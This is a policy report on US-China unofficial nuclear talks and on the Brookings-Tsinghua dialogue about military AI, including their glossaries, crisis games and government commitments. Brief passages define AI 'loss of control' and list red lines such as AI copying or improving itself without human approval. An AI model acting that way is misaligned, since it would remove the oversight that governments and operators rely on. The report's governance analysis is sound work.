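The dialogue ended in stages, so the sources give different years for its end. Roberts writes that DTRA ended its support in 2019, when it made the decision, and Reuters' *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024) gives the same year. Yao gives March 2020, when the closure became formal. Santoro and Gromoll write that the Americans chose in 2019 to "suspend" the talks, which fits a decision that China could still have reversed by setting a date. They also put the last Hawaii meeting in May 2019, but this looks like a mistake, since the programme and Yao both give June.

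### The reasons each side gave

According to Yao, the Americans gave the Chinese side four reasons for ending the funding. First, the Chinese organiser had not responded well enough to repeated requests for another Beijing round after 2017. Second, China's secrecy and growing arsenal now called for official talks. Third, the dialogue had failed to bring about such talks. Fourth, fewer senior Chinese participants were attending, which made the meetings less valuable.

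Roberts adds three more reasons. Each meeting was producing fewer new insights for policy. American officials had warned for years that they might stop supporting the dialogue if Beijing kept refusing official talks, and they now felt they had to follow through. DTRA also wanted to spend its limited money on dialogues among American allies and partners in the region. Roberts reports widespread frustration across the agencies involved, but officials disagreed about whether and how to continue the dialogue.

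He treats poor attendance as only a contributing factor. Santoro (2022) gives it much more weight in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*. He writes that the seniority and quality of the Chinese participants fell sharply from 2018, and that much of the funding dried up as a result. The difference matters for assigning blame because Washington was partly responsible for the poor attendance.

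According to Yao, US visas became harder for Chinese participants to get, officials at US airports harassed several of them, and those who got in faced new security restrictions. Participants began to worry about their personal safety and became less keen to come. Li Bin, the Chinese arms control scholar, adds that the United States had imposed sanctions on organisations that usually took part. Santoro and Gromoll accept some of this. They did not know why the Rocket Force stayed away in 2019, but thought customs and immigration problems were a more likely cause than a protest over sanctions. One part of the US government was therefore making it harder for Chinese participants to attend when another was about to end the talks, partly because too few senior Chinese participants came.

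Visas don't explain why the Beijing rounds didn't take place, because the Americans were the ones who had to travel. Roberts mentions that the Chinese organisers were finding it increasingly difficult to get approval for a meeting in Beijing, which places that obstacle inside their own government. Academics from both countries met in Beijing in the autumn of 2019 for purely unofficial exchanges, so the Chinese government seems to have been willing to tolerate a meeting of scholars but not to approve the larger one with serving officers and officials. The sanctions may well have been the reason, as Yao says they were in 2018.

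At the online review in September 2020, the Chinese experts, for their part, complained that Washington's pursuit of official talks had hindered a dialogue that was benefiting both countries. They thought official talks had so far been an unrealistic aim.

### Why Beijing kept refusing official talks

By 2019 Washington had been trying to start official nuclear talks for nearly three decades. Roberts and Yao describe these attempts:

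| Year | What the governments agreed or offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 and 1996 | High-level agreements to hold official talks | A false start each time |
| 1997 | Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed at a summit to a high-level nuclear dialogue | China proved reluctant to hold it |
| 2006 | President Bush suggested to President Hu that the commanders of the two countries' nuclear forces begin a dialogue | One seminar of experts at the Pentagon in 2008 |
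| About 2011 | The Obama administration invited China to sustained talks on strategic stability | No reply for two years, and no talks afterwards |

Roberts leaves the 1997 summit out of his list of broken agreements, so the entries for 1996 and 1997 may refer to the same episode.

The Chinese gave several reasons for refusing official talks besides the fear that Americans would press them to disclose more. They did not want nuclear weapons to become the "centerpiece" of the relationship, as they had been between Washington and Moscow, and they expected official talks to turn adversarial in the same way. They also saw little sense in discussing strategic stability when the two arsenals were so unequal. They usually answered that China would talk "when the conditions are ripe". Lewis Dunn, a regular American participant, writes that the Americans never learned what those conditions were.

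China also turned down smaller steps. Before the Obama administration finished its 2010 review of nuclear policy, it invited China to comment on its thinking, and China refused. Washington then offered a detailed briefing on the finished review, but only through official channels. China declined that too, and Santoro and Gromoll assume it was confident of getting the information elsewhere.

The Chinese experts were more willing than their government to hold official talks. After Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in California in 2013, many of the experts told the Americans they would recommend such talks, and the organisers were ready to draft an agenda. But the Communist Party rejected the experts' apparently unanimous advice. Roberts suspects that some of them wanted to understand and reduce nuclear risks, while others wanted another place to condemn American weapons programmes. Whatever their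 motives, the participants could not deliver what Washington wanted from the dialogue.

### Nuclear talks after the closure

The Trump administration next tried public pressure. In 2020 it repeatedly invited China to join its negotiations with Russia over New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals. Marshall Billingslea, the president's arms control envoy, said in May that the United States knew how to win arms races and "spend the adversary into oblivion". Chinese experts wondered whether Washington wanted a race.

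China refused the invitation. Li Bin pointed out that the treaty's rules for counting weapons could not apply to China's force, and that nobody in Washington would say what rules might replace them. The invitation also puzzled him, because he remembered American experts wanting to keep China out of such negotiations on the grounds that joining would raise its standing as a nuclear power. He thought experts from both countries should have discussed all this before any official invitation. The dialogue that DTRA had just closed would have been an obvious place to do so.

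Contacts during the pandemic were limited to a few online meetings. In June 2021, evidence became public that China was building more than 100 missile silos in its western desert, and Santoro writes that the build-up created "brand new problems" for the relationship. The two governments did not hold official talks on nuclear arms until November 2023, three years and eight months after DTRA stopped funding the dialogue. Those talks had stalled by June 2024, and Reuters reported that a senior American official had publicly complained about China's responsiveness.

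In the meantime the unofficial talks had restarted. In March 2024 about half a dozen Americans, including former officials, met Chinese scholars and several retired PLA officers for two days in Shanghai. Santoro organised the American side. The State Department knew about the meeting but sent nobody, and its spokesperson told Reuters that such talks could be "beneficial" but could not replace formal negotiations. Reuters calls the meeting both "semi-official" and Track 2. It was Track 2, because no serving American official attended, and it was smaller and less official than the series it revived.

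The Americans asked whether China might use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese participants said China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan because they were convinced it could win with conventional forces. This is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't address what China would do if it were losing. Five months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China would consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist rule.

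In *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Thomas published a translation of an article about the meeting by Liu Chong, a Chinese arms control specialist who took part. Liu's main impression was that the understandings reached before the pandemic were weakening. His best example concerns the Americans' earlier private admission that their country was vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. In Shanghai, a well-known American scholar qualified this, saying that the United States could live with retaliation by a few warheads but not with the "existential threat" of dozens or hundreds.

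Liu thought this made no sense as a position on stability. He argued that if China had a larger force that could survive an attack, the United States would have much less reason to strike first in a crisis, and China would be no more likely to do so itself. He concluded that an American who objected to such a force must want to keep the option of coercing China. One can answer that the extra warheads might also be useful for coercing others, or that the United States cannot know where the growth will stop. But both sides could see from the exchange that the old private formula no longer covered the arsenal China was building. The participants did agree that new technologies, including AI, could speed up a crisis and make it harder to manage.

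In July 2024 China suspended the official talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In an article published that September, Liu blamed Washington for cancelling many official dialogues. The translation adds a note about the Chinese suspension.

Since then experts have met on a wider range of nuclear subjects:

- The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, has supported talks on "fail-safe" measures, meaning safeguards against the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. As NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) records, serving Chinese officials attended the October 2024 meeting in Beijing, while the visitors from the United States and Asia were former officials and experts. After the 2025 meeting, NTI (2026) reported a strong interest in raising the talks to Track 1.5.
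- In July 2025, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026), the academy held five days of unofficial talks on strategic stability with a Harvard project and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences.
- On 28 and 29 July 2026 experts met outside Beijing to discuss nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear materials and facilities from theft and attack. They covered AI for detecting intruders, the security of small reactors, and norms against attacking civilian nuclear plants.

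The last of these meetings took place at a centre the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. Roberts recalls that during the Obama years the DTRA dialogue dropped nuclear security as a regular topic because officials were already so busy with it. Strategic competition has since "derailed" that official work, according to NTI (2026), and by 2026 the subject was left to the experts.

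### What the leaders said in 2026

New START expired in February 2026, and Trump returned to the idea of a three-way limit. WDEF's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* reports that after meeting Xi in Beijing that May, Trump said he had brought up a cap on US, Russian and Chinese warheads and received "a very positive response". According to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), the White House's account of the meeting instead focused on economic ties, and Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi's on a broader strategic understanding between the presidents.

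Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the others that giving up nuclear weapons was "not an easy thing to do". Xi called for every effort to prevent nuclear war, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains the full text of their four-point joint declaration. In the last point, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

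The leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers had already used the words in the first half of that point in January 2022. The promise of a dialogue is more interesting, because Beijing had long refused something similar. But the declaration does not give a date, agenda or level of representation for the talks, or mention limits on weapons. China has consistently rejected three-way negotiations on reductions because, it says, its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. Wang said that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association in Washington, said that the meeting could at best start a process leading to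 sustained talks (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). Given the broken agreements of the 1990s and 2006, it is sensible to wait for the delegations to meet before counting this as a change in Chinese policy.

### Who pays now

Private foundations have taken over at least part of what DTRA used to fund. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2024) gave Pacific Forum a 24-month grant in December 2024 that includes research support for unofficial nuclear talks with China. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Pacific Forum International* show that the Laidir Foundation gave the organization $200,000 in 2023 for US–China nuclear dialogues. Given its date, the gift may have helped pay for the Shanghai meeting.

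Other funders have paid for talks with different participants. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) lists $250,000 for Pacific Forum to start an unofficial dialogue among American, Chinese and Russian experts on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks. The Ford Foundation has given $650,000 since 2022, including $200,000 added in July 2025, for unofficial talks about Taiwan among participants from Taiwan, China and the United States. That grant ended in November 2026.

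No federal agency appears among these funders. The sums are of the same order as DTRA's, which averaged about $330,000 a year, so private donors can evidently afford meetings of this kind, but they can't order serving American officers to attend or arrange for officials to hear what was said. Foundation grants are also short, and Carnegie's ends in December 2026, just when the three governments are supposed to be preparing their own nuclear dialogue.

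### Did the American argument hold up?

American officials' warnings before 2019 in effect rested on three premises: that the unofficial talks let Beijing avoid official ones, that Beijing valued them enough to make some concession to keep them, and that Washington would lose little by ending them.

Some evidence suggests that Beijing was using the unofficial talks as a substitute for official ones. Chinese participants eventually argued that the unofficial talks made official talks unnecessary, and China could decline official briefings and expect to learn the same things informally. But the DTRA series began after the failed agreements of the 1990s, so it can't have caused those refusals. Arms control discussions between scientists from the two countries, which began in 1988, could have served as an earlier substitute, but a much poorer one, because they had no comparable group of serving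 officers and officials.

Closing the series was a rough test of the premise. Official talks took place in November 2023, before the unofficial ones had resumed, as the argument would predict. But they came more than three years after the series closed, and in the same month that Biden and Xi agreed to restart military contacts, so a general improvement in relations explains the timing better. Official talks also fared much the same with and without the DTRA dialogue, since arms sales to Taiwan cut short both the 2008 talks and the 2023 talks.

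The belief that Beijing would make concessions to keep the dialogue had even less support. Chinese experts clearly valued it, and Yao counts the Beijing and Hawaii meetings as the most successful of the nuclear exchanges. But the experts could not agree to official talks, and the leaders who could were ignoring their advice. Washington's own reasons for closing the series should have made it doubt its leverage. If senior officers were staying away and Beijing would not approve a meeting, China's leaders had already shown how little they minded losing the dialogue. By the end, China only had to provide a date for another unofficial meeting to meet DTRA's deadline, and it did not. The deadline fell in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when a large meeting in Beijing would have been impossible anyway, so China's silence in the last few weeks proves little, and the previous eighteen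 months are better evidence of its leaders' indifference.

The one hint that the closure had made an impression came in September 2020, when senior Chinese experts reported a new willingness in Beijing to talk to the United States "on any topic". One said that the government had asked think tanks to suggest subjects. The experts also reported continuing opposition to talks, which seems to have prevailed for another three years.

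Washington came closest to being right in judging that it would lose little by ending the dialogue, at least at first. In the last years of the series, the Americans asked how China would control nuclear weapons on submarines and what role its air force might play, but they learned little of substance, and the Rocket Force had stopped attending. Another round or two would therefore probably not have explained the silos discovered in 2021. Still, Chinese participants had once disclosed a high-level review of the no-first-use promise, and by 2021 there was no regular meeting where anyone could have disclosed something similar about the build-up. Liu's account of the weakening consensus suggests that the loss also grew over time, although the growth of China's arsenal would have strained that consensus anyway.

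Santoro seems to have changed his mind about what such talks need. In 2022 he wrote that reviving them would be "almost pointless" unless both sides agreed that official talks were the urgent goal. In 2024 he ran the Shanghai meeting without that agreement, and afterwards said that both delegations were frustrated but saw reason to continue. William Alberque, a nuclear policy analyst who did not attend, told Reuters that it was important to keep talking to China "with absolutely no expectations".

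That is a low standard, but there is a practical case for it. Until 2018, the unofficial rounds usually went ahead without much delay even when the United States sold arms to Taiwan, while official nuclear talks have twice stopped because of such sales.

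## How the unofficial talks on military AI have been run since 2019

The AI talks between Brookings and CISS, Tsinghua's security centre, began in October 2019, four months after the last nuclear dialogue meeting in Hawaii. Foundations fund the talks, and the two teams normally meet in third countries. The talks therefore don't need Pentagon funding or Beijing's approval to host a round, both of which the nuclear dialogue had lost. By June 2026 the teams had held 14 rounds.

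### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

In July 2019 CISS ran a session on AI governance at the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua hosts. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled in Brookings' 2025 webinar that Brookings then approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, about a dialogue on AI and national security. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) credits Fu and John Allen, a retired American general and then president of Brookings, with starting the dialogue.

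Chris Meserole, who helped set up the American side, wanted the talks for two reasons. People in both capitals were speaking of an AI arms race, but the two countries barely communicated about it. He also believed that nuclear nonproliferation rules had started between two rivals and then spread to other countries, and he hoped rules for military AI might do the same.

The teams have met a little over twice a year, compared with about three times every two years in the nuclear dialogue. Xiao and Zhu write that the teams kept up this pace even when US–China relations were at their worst. During the pandemic they met online, and Meserole thinks it helped a great deal that they already knew each other from dinners and side conversations. Attendance has grown from just over 30 people at the 2024 rounds to over 40 in February 2026. CISS draws on a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts, who also meet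 separately. They held their sixth internal seminar in September 2023, nine days before an online session with the Americans (CISS 2023).

Before the early rounds, each side circulated memos explaining how it understood a topic. Meserole thinks the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. Those memos gave the experts something in writing to counter the fear that the other side would rush unsafe systems into use.

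Xiao and Zhu write that the two think tanks also invited official observers and gave their governments summary reports and progress updates, but don't say whose officials came or how often. Under USIP's strict rule, a session attended by serving officials would no longer be Track 2. CISS also does research commissioned by China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

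One objection to the series is that few participants build AI systems. An interim report from CISS (2024) names 17 Chinese team members and mentions a few others "who prefer not to be identified". Most of those named are scholars of international relations, lawyers or retired officers. They include Liu Chong, who wrote the account of the 2024 nuclear talks in Shanghai. Only Liu Wei, who directs a human–computer interaction laboratory, has a clearly technical job, and nobody on the list works for an AI company.

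The gap has narrowed a little. Two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, one of them in a computing department, helped write the Chinese glossary later in 2024. On the American side, Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. In CISS's 2026 podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?*, Xiao invited the head of an ethics research group at the Chinese company Alibaba to discuss, among other things, what first-hand experience industry could bring to such talks. The organisers seem to accept that they need more of this experience.

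It is harder to judge how freely the Chinese members can speak. During the 2025 webinar, a journalist asked where the two countries' approaches to military AI were similar and where they were diverging. Nobody answered at first, and then Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said that no one present could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the group was still waiting for comparable public statements from the Chinese side.

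The Chinese were much more open about the technology itself. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in all areas. Xiao said that scientists in China were fiercely divided over this. In the nuclear talks, too, Chinese participants had debated policy in front of the Americans but revealed little about their forces. Meserole sees privacy as the answer to this reticence. The teams agreed at the start not to publicise their discussions, and he thinks this reduced the pressure on them.

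### Two glossaries instead of one

The teams soon found that they lacked common definitions, so they set up a working group on terminology. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and 25 terms overlapped. As of September 2023, they planned to publish a joint glossary. Xiao was encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

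Two glossaries came out in August 2024, one written by each side. Xiao and Zhu had claimed that April that the experts had reached "consensus on 25 terms", but this can only have meant agreement about which terms to define, because the definitions differ. The change of plan was at least partly deliberate. At the ninth round, in February 2024, the teams compared definitions of six terms taken from their governments' publications, and Brookings explained that they had not looked for minimal definitions that both sides could accept.

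The entries below come from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), except the Chinese definition of loss of control, which comes from CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator could override it | Either "unacceptable", with five listed features, or "acceptable", if it always stays under human control |
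| Meaningful human control | Operators make conscious, informed decisions, know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful, and have proper training on a tested weapon | A person confirms at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |
| Loss of control | Humans are unable to direct or oversee the system | The system does not follow the objectives people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

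China's five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon come from a paper it submitted to arms control talks in 2022. The weapon can kill, operates without human intervention for the whole mission, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of circumstances or target, and learns in ways that exceed human prediction. A weapon apparently needs all five to count as unacceptable. A drone that chooses its own targets but that an operator can recall is therefore an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition. If Beijing offered to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons", an American who had not read the glossary might think the offer covered far more than it did.

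The entries on human control differ in a similar way. If a commander who knows an area and a weapon well sends the weapon to find and destroy tanks there, that arguably meets the American definition. It fails the Chinese one because nobody confirms the particular target before the strike. CISS adds that "meaningful human control" is a phrase used by scholars, not an official military term.

The second half of the Chinese definition of "loss of control" is close to the American one, but the first half is much broader. It counts a system pursuing the wrong objective as out of control even if its operator can switch it off. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he constructed one, partly from a Chinese governance framework. His definition also covers terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological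 or chemical weapons. If the two governments agreed to warn each other of any "loss of control", they would be promising to report different kinds of events.

The American authors have also redefined "strategic stability", a term that caused trouble in the nuclear talks, as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. This definition covers conventional as well as nuclear war and leaves out arms racing, which had been part of the usual American meaning. They also set a surprisingly low threshold for "existential risk", counting permanent harm to a fifth of the world's population, whereas most writers use the phrase for human extinction or something close to it.

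Brookings stresses that its definitions are unofficial. The two sides have kept adding to their lists. At the February 2025 round, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the project through the terminology group, said at the webinar that the group could keep working when more substantive dialogue became difficult. She values the definitions mainly because explaining them reveals why the two sides see a risk differently.

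### Cases and crisis games

When the talks began, there were few real examples of military AI to study, so the teams invented cases. Xiao and Zhu list lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. The experts discussed how such systems identify targets, whether their use would comply with international law, and what might go wrong with their training data.

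In a parallel series, CISS held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025 with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes two of the scenarios and gives the clearest published example of how CISS works through a case. In the maritime scenario, an AI system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian vessel for something else. The experts examined three problems, each pointing to a different remedy: first gaps and biases in the system's training data, then the commander's reliance on it, and finally the lack of any standard way for agencies and countries to communicate after such an incident. The paper also recommends slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to intervene.

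After discussing cases, the American and Chinese teams began playing them out. Schneider, who wrote many of the scenarios, started with simple ones meant to get people away from their scripts. Some involved the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, and others involved AI-generated disinformation. Even the first attempt included nuclear weapons, and she was surprised that the participants could discuss them.

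Schneider took care that nobody could tell from a scenario which country's system had failed. The nuclear dialogue had used fictitious countries for much the same reason. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to keep an AI mistake in a conventional war from escalating. The two delegations took turns writing scenarios. Schneider found that each delegation's choice of subjects showed what it feared most, but she did not say publicly how the two differed.

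Lu, who took part in the games, concluded that AI can give commanders better information faster but also creates uncertainty that could lead to escalation. He recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping a human involved. This agreement is encouraging, but the design of the games made it likely. Schneider said she could have built them around competition but chose shared dangers instead. The teams were also mixed, so the games can't show how each government would behave in a real crisis, when it would know whether the weapon was its own.

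The subjects have also shifted from weapons towards advanced AI in general. The Bali round covered terms, scenarios and cooperation on AI governance (CISS, 2024), and the next round, in Venice, opened with a session on advanced AI risks (CISS, October 2024). The main sources for the latest two rounds are the organisers' notices, from CISS (2025) for the 13th and Tsinghua CISS for the 14th.

| Round | Date | Place | Among the subjects |
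|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | February 2024 | Munich | The first six glossary terms, mostly about weapons |
| 10 | June 2024 | Bali | Terms, scenarios, AI governance |
| 11 | October 2024 | Venice | Risks of advanced AI |
| 12 | February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | November 2025 | Dubai | Tiers of AI risk, loss of control, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, nuclear and biological security |

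The exercises in Dubai dealt with threats from non-state groups and with AI systems that behave inconsistently. Both countries face these dangers, so they are probably easier to discuss than either military's weapons. They are also further from the question the series was set up to answer, which was what limits on AI in national security the two countries could accept.

### Proposals for governing military AI

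The most detailed published proposals are in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint paper by members of the two delegations. Sisson sets out a model of an AI crisis, and Colin Kahl, Sun Chenghao of CISS and Xiao respond.

Sisson divides a crisis into four phases. It begins with either a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system in a dangerous or provocative way. The system then acts, the action has effects, and the injured country responds. If that response also relies on AI, it creates another opportunity for failure, and the crisis can spiral. The model is useful because it separates the cause of an incident from what the other side can observe. A country that loses a satellite, for example, sees the damage but can't tell whether an error, an unauthorised act or an order caused it.

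Governments can't deal with every possible cause at once, so Sisson offers three ways to set priorities. They could rank dangers by probability multiplied by seriousness, by the number of foreseeable scenarios that lead to a crisis, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. She admits all three are flawed, because there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities, the list of scenarios will be incomplete, and forecasts go out of date. Sun prefers to start with technologies close to deployment while watching the others in case one of them advances suddenly.

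Kahl is more concerned with verification. An outsider can't easily see whether a drone or satellite runs AI software, and the same software may be in use on civilian and military networks. Inspections thorough enough to settle the matter could expose secrets. He therefore looks for "no-regrets" steps that would be worth taking even without verification, and several of them resemble Sun's:

- Kahl wants a shared classification of AI failures and incidents. Sun wants detailed logs that sort errors by their nature and impact.
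- Kahl suggests notifying the other side of peacetime exercises that involve AI, such as drone swarms, and sharing the safety lessons afterwards. Sun suggests advance notice of deployments and reports after operations, which would reveal considerably more.
- Kahl wants a standard procedure for communicating when an AI system has unintended effects, and ways to check that a message on an official line is not a deepfake. Sun wants crisis lines to include technical checks that help distinguish a malfunction from an attack.

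Kahl and Sun differ over human control. Kahl proposes requiring a person to authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime, for example when one side's aircraft intercepts the other's. Sun's rule covers nuclear command and control and the identification of targets in lethal operations, with no exception for wartime. But he would accept either a human "in the loop", who must approve an action, or a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Sun's proposal therefore applies in more situations but is less strict, because a supervised weapon can fire without waiting for approval. He also says the human role must be demonstrable, because in many systems it is a formality.

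Kahl, Xiao and Sun also disagree about what has to come first. Kahl thinks the two countries can take limited steps despite their distrust, as Washington and Moscow did in the Cold War. Xiao calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and traces much of the distrust to American export controls and investment restrictions, which Kahl does not discuss. Sun thinks technical agreements will stay fragile without political trust. Both Chinese authors also give the United Nations a larger role, and Sun hopes for binding rules eventually, whereas Kahl's military proposals are all bilateral. These positions are close to those the two governments take in public, so the paper doesn't show that years of private discussion changed anyone's mind.

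Even the two Chinese authors use "red lines" in different senses. Sun means military uses of AI that every major power should give up. Xiao means sensitive areas in which the two countries will not cooperate, so that they can work together on everything else. An American official who agreed to "discuss red lines" with Beijing would need to clarify which meaning was intended.

Kahl would also add a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command systems. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (September 2026) reports a warning from experts in a US–China dialogue that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. That month, Brookings published another pair of proposals, *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which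 one author gives an American perspective and the other a Chinese one.

### The participants' verdict

The June 2026 report from Tsinghua is positive about the dialogue but gives few details. Its introduction credits the 14 rounds with "continuously deepening mutual understanding". Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar on the Chinese team, writes that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact" without naming an example. He says the next step is to get past bureaucratic barriers and bring the experts' findings into military decisions, which suggests that this has not happened much so far.

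Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge limits. Sun advises the governments to build on principles they already share rather than rush into "substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation", which is more cautious than his suggestions in the joint paper. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Dong observes that the agenda of US–China talks on AI has expanded but barely includes disinformation. Schneider had listed AI-enabled disinformation among the subjects of her scenarios, so the teams had at least touched on it, but evidently not enough for Dong to consider it a subject of cooperation.

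In the Brookings podcast recorded in Geneva and released in July 2026, Ryan Hass described progress as "very jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue would suddenly become more productive. R. David Edelman said the dialogue rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Xiao had claimed in 2025 that the project had built trust, but she meant trust among the experts, while Edelman mainly meant the governments. Both acknowledged that the wider relationship had held the talks back, and Xiao said new sanctions sometimes made it harder to meet.

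All of these judgements come from people who run or attend the talks. The glossaries and the joint paper are better evidence, because outsiders can read them and see that the experts have identified real differences. But outsiders can't see whether anyone learned something new about the other country's military, which was the main achievement of the nuclear dialogue.

Hass put the sceptics' case to Edelman, who replied that unofficial experts can never claim more access than officials but can hope to contribute better ideas. That is a reasonable defence of holding the talks, but it doesn't help outsiders check what the talks achieved. The organisers' best answer is that participants would say less if more of the discussion became public.

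### Other talks about weapons

The expert meeting in Thailand in May 2024 belonged to a different series from the CISS dialogue, which held its ninth round in Munich that February and its tenth in Bali that June. DefenseScoop describes the participants as influential experts with close government ties. The talks covered the safety of military AI, and their best-documented output is the printed definitions of autonomous weapons that Shanahan recalled. The participants spoke to the reporter before the meeting, so their account is better evidence of what they hoped to do there than of what they did.

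Another series of talks covers AI as a nuclear security issue. The Grandview Institute, a Chinese think tank, and Inter Mediate, a British mediation organisation, run this dialogue on strategic security and stability. At its third meeting, in Beijing, participants discussed traditional nuclear deterrence, the effect of AI on nuclear security, and crisis prevention, according to CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supported the meeting. They generally agreed that the two countries should keep talking and explore discussions among the five recognised nuclear powers. The result was modest, but Beijing has often been more comfortable discussing nuclear weapons in that group than alone with Washington.

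### Talks about advanced AI in general

Company staff have had a larger part in talks that are not about weapons. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from the North American AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, which dealt with the risks of advanced AI and with safety research. Unlike the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, these talks included company staff, but they left even less of a public record.

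The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which also began in 2023, bring together leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. It also lists Fu Ying, so the two efforts share at least one senior figure.

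Unlike the military talks, these dialogues aim to produce signed consensus statements. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the scientists agreed on red lines, here meaning things that no AI system should do or be able to do. These included copying or improving itself without human approval, substantially helping someone build weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. In Venice that September, they called for countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and for developers to show that their systems stay within such limits. Scientists can sign these statements fairly easily because they are not describing their own country's weapons, but for the same reason the other side learns nothing from them about what the signatory's military will do.

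The digital economy group that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund deals more with commercial policy. At its eighth meeting, in Beijing in October 2025, people from industry, former officials and academics discussed semiconductors, AI and mobile networks and drafted the group's published recommendations.

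## What the two governments have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, Washington and Beijing announced a handful of commitments on AI, nearly all at meetings between their presidents. None is a treaty or otherwise legally binding. The table compares what each government published, because a promise carries more weight when both put it in writing. The Trump administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI, while most Chinese texts keep the term AI.

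| Date | Commitment | Who announced it | Do both governments' texts contain it? | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Hold government talks on AI | Both governments | Yes | Yes. Delegations met in May 2024 |
| November 2024 | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Yes | No. Command procedures are secret |
| May 2026 | Start a new government dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry and the US Treasury secretary | Both announced talks, but only the American described their purpose | Yes. Officials met in September 2026 |
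| September 2026 | Establish an "SI Dialogue" (in Chinese texts, "AI Dialogue"), with another exchange in November | Both governments | Yes, in almost the same words | Yes, if either side says who met and when |
| September 2026 | Open a communication channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Yes, without defining "incident" | Partly. Either side could announce that the line works, but might keep its use secret |
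| September 2026 | Conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries | China's text names the memorandum | Both sides mentioned faster work on military crisis communication | Yes, once they sign it |
| November 2026 | Involve humans in "major" military actions that use AI | The US Treasury secretary, on television | No. The Chinese text has a general call for human control of AI | No. The secretary did not define "major" |

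### From Woodside to Geneva

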